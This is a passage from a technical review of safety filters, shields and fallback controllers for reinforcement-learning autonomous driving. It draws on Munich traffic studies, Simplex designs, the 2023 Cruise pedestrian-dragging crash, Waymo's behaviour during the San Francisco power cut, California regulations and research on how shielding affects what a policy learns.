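Suppose the policy in the two-car scene wants to accelerate at 3 m/s² for 0.4 s. The car would cover 8 m and reach 21.2 m/s. If it can brake at 7 m/s², it then needs another 32 m to stop, or 40 m in total. That is less than the 44 m available if the car ahead makes an emergency stop, so a predictive filter could accept the action. If the car can brake at only 4 m/s², the total is 64 m and the filter must reject the action. No safe plan exists for that car, since it needs 50 m to stop even if it brakes at once.

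Wang and Althoff's check took 473 milliseconds on average on a server processor, which was too slow for a moving car because a new plan is due every 400 milliseconds. Predicting the other vehicles accounted for 185 milliseconds and the two optimisation steps for 112. Wang and Althoff expect faster code to reduce the total.

They also compared the reachability filter with an earlier barrier filter by Wang, using random actions in place of a trained policy. As they extended the planning horizon from 0.04 s to 4 s, the barrier filter let the car cause a crash or leave the road more and more often, while the reachability filter never did. The barrier filter assumed that vehicles ahead would brake in their lanes, which is a poor prediction several seconds ahead. However, it was designed to correct one step at a time, so the longer horizons tested it outside its intended use.

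### When no action is permitted

Suppose a car travelling at 15 m/s cuts in only 15 m ahead. The margin h = d − 1.4v drops to −13 m, and the barrier with a decay rate of 0.5 requires braking of at least 8.2 m/s². If the following car can brake at only 8 m/s², no action satisfies the inequality, so the quadratic program has no solution.

The earlier barrier filter, from Wang (2022), *Ensuring Safety of Learning-Based Motion Planners Using Control Barrier Functions*, deals with this by relaxing its conditions. It first requires the car only to avoid colliding with the vehicle behind, not to keep a safe distance from it. It then lowers γ where the margin is already negative, which gives the car more time to return to the safe set. In the cut-in example, lowering γ from 0.5 to 0.47 is enough to make full braking acceptable. The relaxed program always favours a quick return to the safe set, but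 the car has no safety guarantee until it gets there.

A predictive filter can fall back on its previous plan. If that plan runs out, Wang and Althoff's car switches to an emergency planner that brakes or accelerates as hard as possible, depending on where the danger is. RSS always prescribes a response, but the response may not prevent a crash if the other car has violated RSS's assumptions. How the car should continue after an emergency action is a separate design problem.

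It is better to know in advance that a safe action will always exist. This property is called realizability. For simple rules, engineers can prove it by hand. Take two cars that can both brake at a rate b, and let the margin be

h = d + v_f² / (2b) − v² / (2b)

which is the gap that would remain if both made an emergency stop now. If both cars brake at b, the gap changes at the rate v_f − v, and the other two terms change at −v_f and +v. The sum is zero, so the margin stays the same. If the car ahead brakes less, the margin grows. Full braking therefore always satisfies the barrier condition while the margin is positive or zero. Wang used a margin of this kind for the vehicle in front. The 1.4-second margin lacks this property, because a car with limited brakes can reach a state from which it cannot keep the margin positive.

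Longer lists of rules need an automatic check. Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2024), in *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, developed one for a small robot that navigates around obstacles using laser distance sensors. Before the robot moves, their software checks whether every possible combination of sensor readings and past actions leaves at least one action that satisfies all the rules. No algorithm can settle this question for rules about continuous quantities in general, but Kim and colleagues proved that one can for a restricted class, in which the present state and action determine the next values that matter to the rules.

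Testing alone can miss situations in which the robot has no safe action. With one set of rules, the robot always had a safe action in 500 test runs, but the check showed that it could still reach a situation with none. Another version of the rules left it without a safe action in 336 of 500 runs. The check is done in advance, so it takes no computing time while driving, but Kim and colleagues list the time needed to compute a replacement action as an open problem.

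### Tests on recorded German traffic

Researchers at the Technical University of Munich have tested several of these filters with recordings of real traffic. They removed one vehicle from each recording and gave a simulated car the same starting point and destination. Each filtered policy also trained with its filter on.

The first of these studies, from 2020 and reprinted in Krasowski (2024), *Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with lane changes on motorways. The policy only chooses whether to stay in its lane or move left or right, and a conventional planner works out possible paths for each choice. The safety layer adds an emergency stop to the end of every path. It uses this stop only to check that the path ends in a safe state, and the car never performs it. If every path for a choice could lead to a collision with another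 vehicle, the layer removes that choice. If no choice remains, a verified cruise controller takes over.

Wang's barrier filter corrects the policy's acceleration and turning rate directly. It combines conditions for surrounding vehicles, lane boundaries and the speed limit with 16 linear inequalities that approximate tyre grip.

City driving came next, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving using Invariably Safe Braking Sets* by Krasowski, Zhang and Althoff, which used recordings from two crossroads and a T-junction in Aachen. The policy has 63 ordinary actions, which combine three lane choices, three directions and seven accelerations. One check keeps the car at a safe distance in its lane, and another stops it from entering any part of the junction that another vehicle could reach at the same time. The fallback is either to brake to a standstill or to accelerate out of the junction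 and then stop.

The table shows the results on test scenes that the policies had not seen in training. The two lane-change rows are for different neural networks, one with a memory of earlier moments and one without.

| Test | Collisions without filter | Collisions with filter | Destination reached without filter | Destination reached with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane changes, network with memory | 1.3% | 0% | 95.0% | 87.5% |
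| Lane changes, network without memory | 0.8% | 0% | 97.1% | 75.4% |
| Barrier filter, recorded motorway | 3.1% | 0% | 83.4% | 93.2% |
| Barrier filter, simulated traffic that reacts | 0.9% | 0% | 88.0% | 68.8% |
| First crossroads | 4.1% | 0% | 65.9% | 29.9% |
| Second crossroads | 7.2% | 0% | 44.4% | 25.3% |
| T-junction | 1.4% | 0% | 75.0% | 28.8% |

The zeros refer only to collisions that the automated car caused. The filters are designed to ensure what the Munich group calls legal safety, which means that the car causes no collision as long as others obey the traffic rules. The other vehicles replay recorded traffic and can't react to the automated car, so some of them drive into it. When Wang and Althoff tested their reachability filter with random actions in 2,816 motorway scenes, 11.5% of the scenes ended in a collision that they attributed to another vehicle, and none ended in a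 collision that the automated car had caused.

The case for these filters rests mainly on their proofs. Wang's recorded motorway test had about 900 scenes, and a filter that failed once in 300 scenes could plausibly have passed it without a crash. The proofs depend on simplifications. Wang assumed that all vehicles brake equally well and react instantly, and acknowledged that one bound on sideways movement was not formally correct.

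### What caution costs

Filtering reduced progress by between zero and 46 percentage points, with the largest reduction at the T-junction. In recorded motorway traffic, Wang's filtered policy reached its destination more often than the unfiltered one. Wang suggests that this was because the policy no longer had to learn safety, so training could focus on reaching the destination. In simulated traffic that reacted to the car, the filtered policy reached its destination less often than the unfiltered one, although a version that was also penalized for each correction reached 82.4% of its destinations.

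The junction results are much worse, and Krasowski and colleagues traced the cause by switching on one check at a time. With only the lane check, the car reached its destination more often than the unfiltered car at both crossroads and slightly less often at the T-junction. With only the junction check, it did worse at all three. That check ignores right of way, so the car waits for any vehicle that could physically reach its path, including those that have to give way to it. Neither check alone prevented all collisions.

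Even these results come from simplified traffic. Krasowski and colleagues left out pedestrians and cyclists, gave the simulated car the exact position and speed of every vehicle, and excluded scenes that began in an unsafe state.

Assumptions about other drivers could recover some of the lost progress. If the filter assumes that others give way when they should, the car can use gaps it now has to pass up, but the guarantee no longer covers drivers who ignore the rule. Assumptions about physical limits involve the same trade-off. The lane-change study assumed that every car can brake at 11.5 m/s², which few cars can do even on a dry road, and that the automated car reacts in 0.32 s. For the two cars at 20 and 15 m/s, its formula gives a required gap of only 14 m, about a quarter of the 54 m from RSS with the settings above. The filtered policies always kept the study's safe distance, which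 the human drivers in the recordings sometimes did not, and still drove at almost the same average speed.

Extra rules can also help a cautious car keep moving. Kim and colleagues tested their shield on a robot whose policy received no sensor data. Without the shield, the robot crashed in 78% of runs and reached its target in 22%. A shield against collisions stopped the crashes, but the robot often moved back and forth until time ran out, and it reached the target in only 40% of runs. Adding a rule against repeating the same action in the same place raised this to 47%, and it rose to 69% when the shield also chose the safe action closest to the policy's own. About 1% of runs with the extra rule still ended in a collision because the robot's sensors did not cover all of its surroundings.

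A rule against repetition would not help a car at a busy junction, where waiting is often the only action that passes the check. Krasowski and colleagues had recordings from a fourth site in Aachen, a more complex T-junction, but left them out of the study. Without information about traffic signs and lights, the filtered car mostly stood still there.

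## What should the vehicle do once it has been overridden or stopped?

When a safety layer rejects the policy's action, another controller has to drive the car. That fallback controller needs enough room to maneuver, and it must eventually either return control to the policy or stop the car.

### Taking over in time

The usual design for this is the Simplex architecture, which combines an unverified controller that performs well, such as a learned policy, with a verified fallback controller and a decision module that switches between them. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares it to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes, in which the student may drive as long as the instructor can still step in. As with a shield, the safety proof covers only the fallback and the switch, and assumes nothing about the policy.

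Unlike a predictive safety filter, a Simplex switch discards the policy's action, and a fallback controller drives the vehicle until the danger has passed. Simplex takes less computation than reachability analysis, so *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) recommends it for systems with limited processing power.

The switching logic must account for which states the fallback can still recover from. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines the set of recoverable states so that, if the fallback takes over in one of them, the car stays within the set and breaks no safety rule. This set can be smaller than the safe set, because a fallback that only brakes cannot use an escape route that requires steering.

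The switch must also act before the car reaches the edge of this set, because the policy's action stays in force until the next check. Suppose a car at 20 m/s approaches a stationary lorry and its fallback brakes at 8 m/s², so it needs 25 m to stop. If the policy accelerates at 3 m/s² during the tenth of a second before the next check, the car covers 2 m and then needs almost 26 m to stop, so the switch must act while the lorry is still about 28 m away. If the checks are half a second apart, the switch must act at about 39 m.

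A fallback can be very simple. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which uses a preset roll-and-pull manoeuvre to stop aircraft from flying into the ground. A car in traffic usually needs a more flexible fallback, because the space around it keeps changing.

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Runtime Safety Assurance for Learning-enabled Control of Autonomous Driving Vehicles*, built such a system for driving, called Simplex-Drive. A policy trained by deep RL drives until a verified switch hands control to a fallback based on velocity obstacles. A nearby vehicle's velocity obstacle is the set of velocities that would cause a collision with it, and the fallback picks a velocity outside all of these sets. The team proved the design correct and tested it on lane changes in dense simulated traffic. The car stayed safe even when the policy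 drifted away from safe states, and the team reported no loss of performance. However, the tests covered only one manoeuvre, and basic velocity obstacles assume that other vehicles hold their speed and direction, which drivers in dense traffic often don't.

### Handing back control

If control returns to the policy as soon as the car is back inside the limit that triggered the switch, the policy and the fallback can repeatedly trade control, which engineers call chattering. Suppose a car is following a slower vehicle, the policy always accelerates at 3 m/s², and the fallback always brakes at 8 m/s². The fallback brakes briefly until the gap is acceptable, then the policy accelerates until the gap is too small again. To hold a steady average speed, the car would have to brake hard about 27% of the time and accelerate for the rest. This is unpleasant for passengers and confusing for the driver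 behind.

Rapid switching between controllers can destabilise a vehicle even if each controller is stable by itself. For this reason, *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), which considers RL controllers with a traditional fallback, treats stability as a design requirement alongside safety. The usual remedy is to make the condition for returning control stricter than the condition for taking it away. For example, the fallback might take over when the gap falls below 28 m and keep control until it exceeds 40 m. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) models the return of control with a separate condition. Engineers can also require the fallback to drive for a minimum time. Both remedies leave the cautious fallback in control for longer, so the car makes slower progress.

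*Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) avoids sudden changes by mixing the two controllers' outputs. With 70% of the weight on accelerating at 3 m/s² and 30% on braking at 8 m/s², the car would slow gently at 0.3 m/s². But a proof about the fallback doesn't cover a mixture. If the policy steers left around an obstacle and the fallback steers right, averaging the two sends the car straight into the obstacle.

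None of these rules checks whether the policy can drive safely from the state in which it regains control. If the policy responds badly whenever another car cuts in, a wider gap only delays the next override.

### Returning only where the policy is safe

Guan and Li (2026), in *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving*, make the return depend on the policy itself. They define a policy's feasible set as the states from which that policy, left alone, stays safe forever. Finding it resembles the backward search for a shield's safe set, but the search follows only the action that the policy would actually take. If F₀ contains every state that is not already unsafe, each round computes

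F_{k+1} = {s in F₀ : f(s, π(s)) in F_k}

where π(s) is the policy's action in state s and f is the model of the car's motion.

Guan and Li define the recoverable set as the states outside the feasible set from which some correction can bring the car safely back into it. The feasible set includes only the states where this particular policy drives well, so it excludes other safe states. In a small demonstration with a motorway and a slip road, a car in some positions on the slip road could stay safe but could not get back to the part of the main road that the policy could handle. Guan and Li's method does not intervene in such states.

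The corrected policy is

π_r(s) = π(s) + g(s)·δ(s)

where δ is a learned correction and g is a gate, equal to 1 in the recoverable set and 0 in the feasible set. The original network never changes. RL trains the correction, with a reward for getting back to the feasible set and a discount for each step it takes, so the fastest safe return scores highest.

Guan and Li proved that the car stays safe if every disturbance leaves it in one of the two sets. The proof assumes that each action has only one possible outcome and that the sets are known exactly. The sets aren't known exactly on the road, so two neural networks estimate them while the car drives. The feasibility network learned from simulated drives of limited length. If the car didn't collide or leave the drivable area during a drive, every state in that drive counted as feasible, even if a crash would have followed a second later.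 The formal guarantee therefore doesn't cover the version that Guan and Li tested.

In that version, the gate opens when the feasibility estimate falls below 0.3 and the recoverability estimate is at least 0.1. It closes only when the feasibility estimate rises above 0.9. The gap between the two feasibility thresholds limits chattering, which is rapid switching between open and closed.

Guan and Li tested it on 1,708 scenarios from nuPlan, a collection of recorded city driving. The original policy hit something or left the drivable area in 244 of them. The corrected policy drove safely in 117 of those 244, which they report as a 48% fall in safety incidents. But it also failed in 13 of the 1,464 scenarios that the original policy had handled safely, so the total number of unsafe scenarios fell from 244 to 140, a reduction of 43%.

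Retraining the whole network on the same unsafe scenarios did far worse, repairing 45.5% of the failures but causing 593 new ones. The gate protects against such damage because it rarely opens when the policy is driving well. In the scenarios that were safe to begin with, the correction was active 1.2% of the time. The gate is weaker at detection and recovery, and it never opened in about 17% of the unsafe scenarios.

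In one recorded scene, the car was slowing for a red light under the original policy when another vehicle pulled into its path from the side. The car braked harder but still collided with it. With the correction, the gate opened three times in about four seconds. The car sped up each time and passed the other vehicle with half a metre to spare. Removing either of the first two corrections led to a crash. The other vehicle was replaying a recording and couldn't react, so a real encounter might have gone differently. Still, the scene shows why a fallback that can only brake is sometimes not enough.

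### Choosing a place to stop

Sometimes the car cannot go back to normal driving, because a sensor has failed or the road ahead is outside its abilities. It must then reach a minimal risk condition, which usually means stopping somewhere suitable. Switching off the driving system is not enough. In October 2021 a Pony.ai test vehicle hit a road divider and a traffic sign after its driving system shut down. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a diagnostic check had mistaken a harmless rounding discrepancy for an error in the car's location, and the car hit the sign within 2.5 seconds of the shutdown.

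A suitable place to stop depends on how much of the car still works. Cruise, a robotaxi company majority-owned by General Motors, ranked its cars' faults on a five-step scale. With a minor fault, a car could finish its trip or its shift. With a more serious one, it pulled over. If it lost part of its main driving system, it slowed gradually while avoiding places such as junctions, and if it lost the whole system, it stopped quickly in its lane.

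This ranking places a stop at the roadside above a stop in traffic. That is usually right, but reaching the roadside requires the car to keep moving for a while after something has gone wrong.

### The Cruise crash of October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan in San Francisco struck a pedestrian who was crossing 5th Street against the signal and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The investigation report that Cruise (2024) filed with California's Public Utilities Commission includes a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. The table gives times relative to the moment the Cruise car touched the pedestrian.

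| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at about 35 km/h |
| −0.78 s | She lands in the Cruise car's lane |
| −0.25 s | The Cruise car starts to brake and steer right |
| 0 s | It hits her at about 30 km/h |
| 1.78 s | It comes to a stop |
| 1.83 s | It starts moving again to pull over |
| 5.8 s | A mismatch in wheel speeds triggers an immediate stop |
| 8.8 s | It comes to rest, having dragged her about 6 m |

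Exponent concluded that the first impact might have been unavoidable. To miss the pedestrian completely, the car would have had to command its brakes the moment she landed, and a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. The car's software had predicted paths for the Nissan and the pedestrian that could meet, but its planner did not account for the possibility that they would collide and she would end up in the car's lane.

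The second movement had different causes. After a collision, the car could either make an emergency stop or pull over and stop in the outermost lane, depending partly on where the impact had occurred. Just before contact, the lidar sensors detected only the pedestrian's raised leg. The software placed her beside the car, classified the collision as a side impact and selected the pull-over response. The car was already in the outermost lane and should have stayed where it was, but a labelling error in its map misplaced the edge of that lane. The software therefore did not classify the position as a valid stopping place, and the car drove on.

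Exponent found no hardware faults or software malfunctions that could have contributed to the incident. The fallback worked as specified, but relied on a wrong estimate of where the pedestrian was. A formal proof of the pullover manoeuvre would not have prevented this unless it allowed for that kind of error. Exponent also noted that an attentive human driver would have been aware of an impact and would have found out what had happened before driving on.

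A safer rule would keep the car still after any possible contact with a person until somebody has checked around and underneath it. The stopped car would block a lane, sometimes when it had only hit something harmless like a plastic bag.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, accusing the company of failing to disclose the pullover and the dragging. Cruise never regained permission to run cars without a driver.

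### The San Francisco power cut

Staying still can also be the wrong choice. On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and put traffic lights out across the city. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to proceed. The robotaxis crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Requests came in faster than staff could answer, and waiting cars added to the congestion.

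The Assembly's briefing reports 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to get cars moved, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes.

Remote assistance needs few staff because cars seldom ask for help at the same time. Suppose each of 800 cars asks once every two hours, and each answer takes 30 seconds. Four people could then handle the resulting 400 requests an hour. If a power cut makes every car ask once every five minutes, the company needs 80 people. The company could add staff, but it would be better for the cars to make more of these decisions alone, as long as those decisions are safe. Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution early in its deployment. After the power cut, it began giving its cars information about regional outages so that they would more decisively cross junctions where the traffic lights are out.

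Philip Koopman, an expert on automated driving at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He blamed an "operational management failure" and argued that Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as the problems began. Waymo eventually paused it, telling its cars to pull over and then returning them to their depots in waves.

Some robotaxis were also blocking each other. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society pointed out that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the remote assistance system treats every car separately. The risk posed by cars in the minimal risk condition also depends on how many have stopped. A single car stopped in a lane may pose little danger, but fifty can close a route that ambulances need.

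### What police and firefighters can order

California's rules distinguish two kinds of remote worker. A remote driver performs some or all of the driving in real time. A remote assistant doesn't steer or brake but gives the car information, changes its destination or task, or tells it to fall back to a minimal risk condition. According to the Assembly's briefing, both must be able to immobilise the car, bring it to a controlled stop and follow instructions from first responders. They need a driving licence, but the DMV accepts foreign ones, so they can work from abroad.

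Most emergency commands go through the manufacturer. Since July 2026, manufacturers have had to staff an emergency telephone line whenever their cars are on public roads and answer calls within 30 seconds. A firefighter standing next to a car must be able to reach the remote staff just as quickly through a two-way voice link.

Officials can also order driverless cars out of an area. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes this electronic order, called emergency geofencing. The company has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave, and no more driverless cars may enter. The DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* adds that the official who issues the order sets its duration and can extend it. A car that is stuck in a jam or waiting for a remote assistant may be unable to leave, even if the company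 passes on the order promptly.

For a car that doesn't move, the rules require companies to give first responders access to any manual override. Each company must also publish a plan for approaching the car, checking whether it is driving itself, immobilising it, disconnecting its power and removing it from the road. These physical methods matter most in a disaster such as an earthquake, which could cut the mobile network that remote assistance and geofencing depend on. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman said regulators should demand proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake.

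Police can issue a notice of noncompliance when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. The manufacturer must pass it to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer saw a clear danger of injury. The notice carries no set penalty. *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (International Business Times UK, 2026) reports that a new California law, SB 1246, allows local penalties of up to $10,000 when a robotaxi obstructs emergency responders for more than 30 minutes. The law also requires stronger operator support from 2028.

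Companies must also report immobilisations to the DMV, including how long each one lasted and whether the car was blocking an emergency vehicle. The definition covers a driverless car that stops in an active lane, cannot continue and needs somebody to retrieve it or drive it away. The Assembly's briefing cites the power cut as an example. Read literally, though, the definition leaves out a car that waits ten minutes for a remote assistant's answer and then drives on by itself, even if it was blocking a fire engine.

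## What does a shield do to the policy that learns behind it?

A policy learns from the rewards that follow its actions. If a shield changes an action during training, the reward reflects the action the car took rather than the one the policy chose. The effect on learning depends on how the shield changes the action and on which of the two actions the algorithm credits with the reward.

### Three ways to correct an action

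*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) divides the methods into masking, replacement and projection. Masking, which pre-shields use, removes the unsafe actions before the policy chooses. Replacement lets the policy choose and swaps an unsafe choice for a fallback controller's action or a random safe one. Projection, which barrier filters use, swaps an unsafe choice for the nearest safe action.

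In the earlier example, a car travelling at 20 m/s was 30 m behind a slower one, and the barrier filter required it to brake at 2.9 m/s² or harder. Suppose the policy brakes at 8 m/s² with a probability of 10%, brakes at 4 m/s² with 20%, holds its speed with 30% and accelerates with 40%. Only the two braking actions are safe. The table shows what the car then does.

| Correction | Brakes at 8 m/s² | Brakes at 4 m/s² |
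|---|---|---|
| Masking | 33% | 67% |
| Replacement with full braking | 80% | 20% |
| Replacement with a random safe action | 45% | 55% |
| Projection | 10% | 90% |

Masking removes the unsafe actions and scales up the probabilities of the safe ones by the same factor, so a policy that prefers gentle braking to harder braking by two to one keeps that preference. The other methods distort such preferences. Projection moves every unsafe choice to the edge of the safe range, so the car practises the actions at that edge far more than the rest. A fixed fallback does the same for the fallback action. Random replacement swaps each unsafe choice for a safe action picked uniformly at random, which helps exploration but ignores what the policy has learned.

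In tests by Krasowski and colleagues, projecting an unsafe action to the edge of the safe range also often left few safe actions for the next step. Several unsafe choices in a row could therefore quickly leave the agent almost no room to manoeuvre.

### Which action gets the credit

With masking, the car always carries out the action the policy chooses, so it is clear which action earned the reward. But the policy never tries the blocked actions during training, so it will not have learned to avoid them if engineers later remove the mask.

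When a shield replaces or projects the policy's action, the learning algorithm can credit the reward to either the action the policy chose or the one the shield executed. Suppose the policy chooses to accelerate and the shield brakes at 4 m/s² instead. Crediting the reward to acceleration suits on-policy learning, which needs the policy's own choices, but it makes accelerating look as good as braking.

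The algorithm can instead credit the reward to the braking, which is the right action, but the policy didn't choose to brake. Off-policy algorithms can use such experience, while on-policy algorithms become biased because they assume the current policy produced it. The bias tends to be worse with replacement than with projection, because replacement usually moves the action further from anything the policy would have done.

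A third option is to credit the policy's choice to accelerate but subtract a penalty for the shield's intervention. The algorithm can also store two records, one for the penalised choice and one for the shield's braking.

### When every unsafe action scores the same

In continuous control, projection can leave the algorithm with no indication of how to improve. If the car must brake at 2.9 m/s² or harder, the filter replaces every weaker action with braking at exactly 2.9 m/s², so accelerating at 2 m/s² and braking at 1 m/s² earn the same reward. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this action aliasing.

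Many algorithms improve the policy with a critic, a second network that estimates the return from each action, and move the policy's action in the direction that raises this estimate. Under action aliasing, an accurate critic's estimate is flat across the unsafe range, so it gives no direction. If the best action is to brake at 5 m/s², a policy that proposes to accelerate may never find it, and the car keeps braking at 2.9 m/s². With steering as well as braking, the algorithm can still improve the action along the edge of the safe set but gets no signal to move inside it. An inaccurate critic can help because its errors create slopes where there should be none.

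Engineers can also build the projection into the policy as its last layer, so that the algorithm calculates how a change in the proposed action alters the executed one. But changing the proposal from +2 to +1 m/s² doesn't change the braking, so the derivative is zero and the problem reappears.

Markgraf and colleagues proved that both designs have the same best achievable return. For algorithms with a stochastic policy and a critic that evaluates only states, even the training updates are identical. With deterministic policies, the two designs can learn different behaviour. In tests, aliasing did more harm when the projection was part of the policy, but with suitable remedies this design matched or beat the other in a range of tasks.

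The usual remedy is a penalty that grows with the size of the correction:

penalty = w‖u − u_safe‖²

where u is the proposed action, u_safe is the executed one and w is a weight. With w at 0.1, proposing to accelerate at 2 m/s² costs 2.4, while proposing to brake at 1 m/s² costs 0.36. The smaller penalty for the second proposal gives the algorithm a direction towards the safe range. A constant penalty only separates safe actions from unsafe ones and leaves the unsafe range flat.

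### An early comparison

Krasowski and colleagues compared the three kinds of correction on two simulated balancing tasks, an inverted pendulum and a drone that moved in a vertical plane while random disturbances pushed it. They used five learning algorithms and ran each configuration with ten random seeds. Every shielded run stayed safe, while unshielded algorithms still broke the safety limits after their performance had levelled off.

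On the drone task, random replacement earned the highest average reward and needed the fewest interventions. A constant penalty for each intervention improved both replacement and projection, and raised their average reward above that of the unshielded algorithms. Crediting the executed action helped projection but made replacement worse, most clearly with PPO, an on-policy algorithm.

The ranking may not carry over to driving. Staying upright is both the goal and the safety requirement in these tasks, while a car usually has to give up some speed to be safer. The test of continuous masking also used a crude mask, which could represent the safe actions only as a box with the same centre as the full action range. In the two-car example, such a box couldn't describe a safe range that lies entirely on the braking side.

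### Relying on the shield

If unsafe choices carry no penalty, training does not teach the policy to avoid them. A car could learn to accelerate towards every vehicle ahead because the shield always brakes in time. This is safe as long as the shield works, but the ride is rough and a fault in the shield would be dangerous.

Switching the shield off shows how much the policy depends on it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall, 2026) tests this with a shield for systems whose dynamics are unknown. The shield learns the dynamics with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. It allows the policy's action only if a backup controller could then, with high probability, return the system to a known safe region within a fixed number of steps. Once the model had enough data, the shield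 prevented all violations in the tests, but the policy was still unsafe without the shield, even at the end of training.

Another measure is the number of times the shield intervenes. In Goodall's test with a simulated one-legged robot, the shield intervened at every step, so the backup controller alone kept the robot from ever falling. The robot's score of 1,000 equals the reward for staying upright for 1,000 steps, with no reward for hopping forward.

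Penalties can reduce the number of interventions, but the right size is hard to find. In *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Thumm, Pelat and Althoff (2023) trained a simulated robot to reach buttons while avoiding moving obstacles. A fixed penalty of 0.01 per intervention made no difference. With a penalty of 0.1, the robot learned never to trigger the shield but did much worse at its task. In other cases a penalty works well, as it did for Wang's motorway filter in reactive traffic.

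Thumm and colleagues changed the training procedure instead. Each action in their system lasts for several time steps, but the shield checks only the next step followed by a stop. They added an earlier check of the whole action followed by a stop. If the action fails this check, one version tries random alternatives until one passes, and the other shortens the planned movement to end before the obstacle.

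They tested this with a simulated robot arm working near a person. The ordinary shield triggered an emergency stop in 2.5% of steps, or about ten times in a 400-step episode. Both versions cut this to about one stop per episode, with little or no loss of performance. In the obstacle-avoidance tasks, the random version often failed to find a safe alternative, and shortening the movement worked better. They also tried constrained RL, which limited the number of interventions. In the arm task, it never produced a policy that both performed well and triggered few stops.

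The tenfold reduction counts only emergency stops. The earlier check still overrides the policy, so the arm moves more smoothly, but the policy may depend on correction as much as before. Intervention counts therefore measure dependence reliably only if they include every layer that can change an action.

### What filtering costs

Researchers disagree about whether a policy must give up performance to train behind a filter. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, proved that in principle it need not. Their theorem concerns a perfect filter, which leaves every safe action unchanged and replaces every unsafe action with a safe one. Under such a filter

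best return with the filter = best return of any safe policy

The proof uses two observations. The filter never alters a safe policy, so that policy earns the same return with or without it. The filter also carries out only safe actions, whatever a policy proposes, so no filtered policy can earn more than the best safe one.

The theorem requires that training starts in the safe set, that the dynamics, rewards and filter stay the same, and that the filter remains in place after training. Under these conditions, an algorithm that converges without a filter also converges with one. The theorem doesn't cover how long convergence takes, and it compares the result only with other safe policies, so a policy that sometimes crashes may earn more reward.

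The theorem is also consistent with a policy that relies completely on the shield. If the shield replaces an unsafe action with the best safe action, a policy that proposes the unsafe action still earns the maximum return.

Oh and colleagues tested the idea with a simulated wheeled robot. In one task it had to reach a goal without hitting pillars, and in the other it had to circle quickly inside a wall. Before each action, the filter simulated that action followed by a learned fallback and checked that the robot could come to a stop. The filtered policies had no violations in five training runs per task, and they matched or beat the unfiltered ones. In the circling task they also learned faster, probably because they wasted less experience on crashes. But nothing else moved in these tasks, so the robot was always safe once it stopped. This makes a permissive filter much easier to build than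 it would be on a motorway.

Goodall's results are much less favourable in a task called cartpole2, where a cart must keep a pole upright and earns a point whenever it moves at a target speed. The table compares the recovery-based shield with two shields that know the exact dynamics and two unshielded methods that limit violations on average.

| Method | Average return | Safe |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery-based shield | 31 | 100% |
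| Model predictive shield, exact dynamics | 43 | 100% |
| Dynamic model predictive shield, exact dynamics | 65 | 100% |
| Constrained policy optimisation | 152 | 98% |
| PPO with a Lagrange multiplier | 171 | 81% |

These results are consistent with the theorem. The policy that earned 171 was often unsafe, so its return isn't a fair benchmark for a safe policy. But the policy that earned 152 was safe 98% of the time, which suggests that safety alone doesn't explain a return of 31.

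The recovery-based shield is also far from perfect in the theorem's sense. It blocks any action from which its simple linear backup controller might fail to recover, even if a better controller could. Goodall notes that performance depends critically on the backup controller and on the size of the region it can keep safe. With the dynamic predictive shield, reward was twice as high and safety was perfect, although the task was an easier, noise-free version and the results varied a lot between runs.

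Training also differed. Oh and colleagues trained the policy with the filter on, so it learned which actions would actually take effect. Goodall improved the policy in short simulated runs that had no shield and ended when the policy became unsafe, so it learned to act as if nothing would override it. We can't tell from the scores how much of the loss came from this training and how much from the restrictive shield.

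The same shield did not reduce reward in some other tasks. On a simulated road with a speed limit, the shielded policy received a reward of 23.0, compared with 22.9 for PPO with a Lagrange multiplier, which was never safe.

For a car, the theorem's result also depends on what the filter assumes about other drivers. The policies in the Aachen junction tests did badly even though they had trained with their filter on. Even a perfect filter that ignored right of way would make a car drive slowly, because the best policy that is safe against every driver who might fail to give way is slow.

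### Choosing a better replacement

When engineers add a shield to a policy that trained without it, the choice of safe action to replace an unsafe one matters. With a perfect filter and unlimited training, the policy can learn to propose the best safe action itself, so any safe replacement will do. Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux point out in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that a shield acting only at the last moment can make a robot oscillate at the edge of the safe set or get stuck before it reaches its goal.

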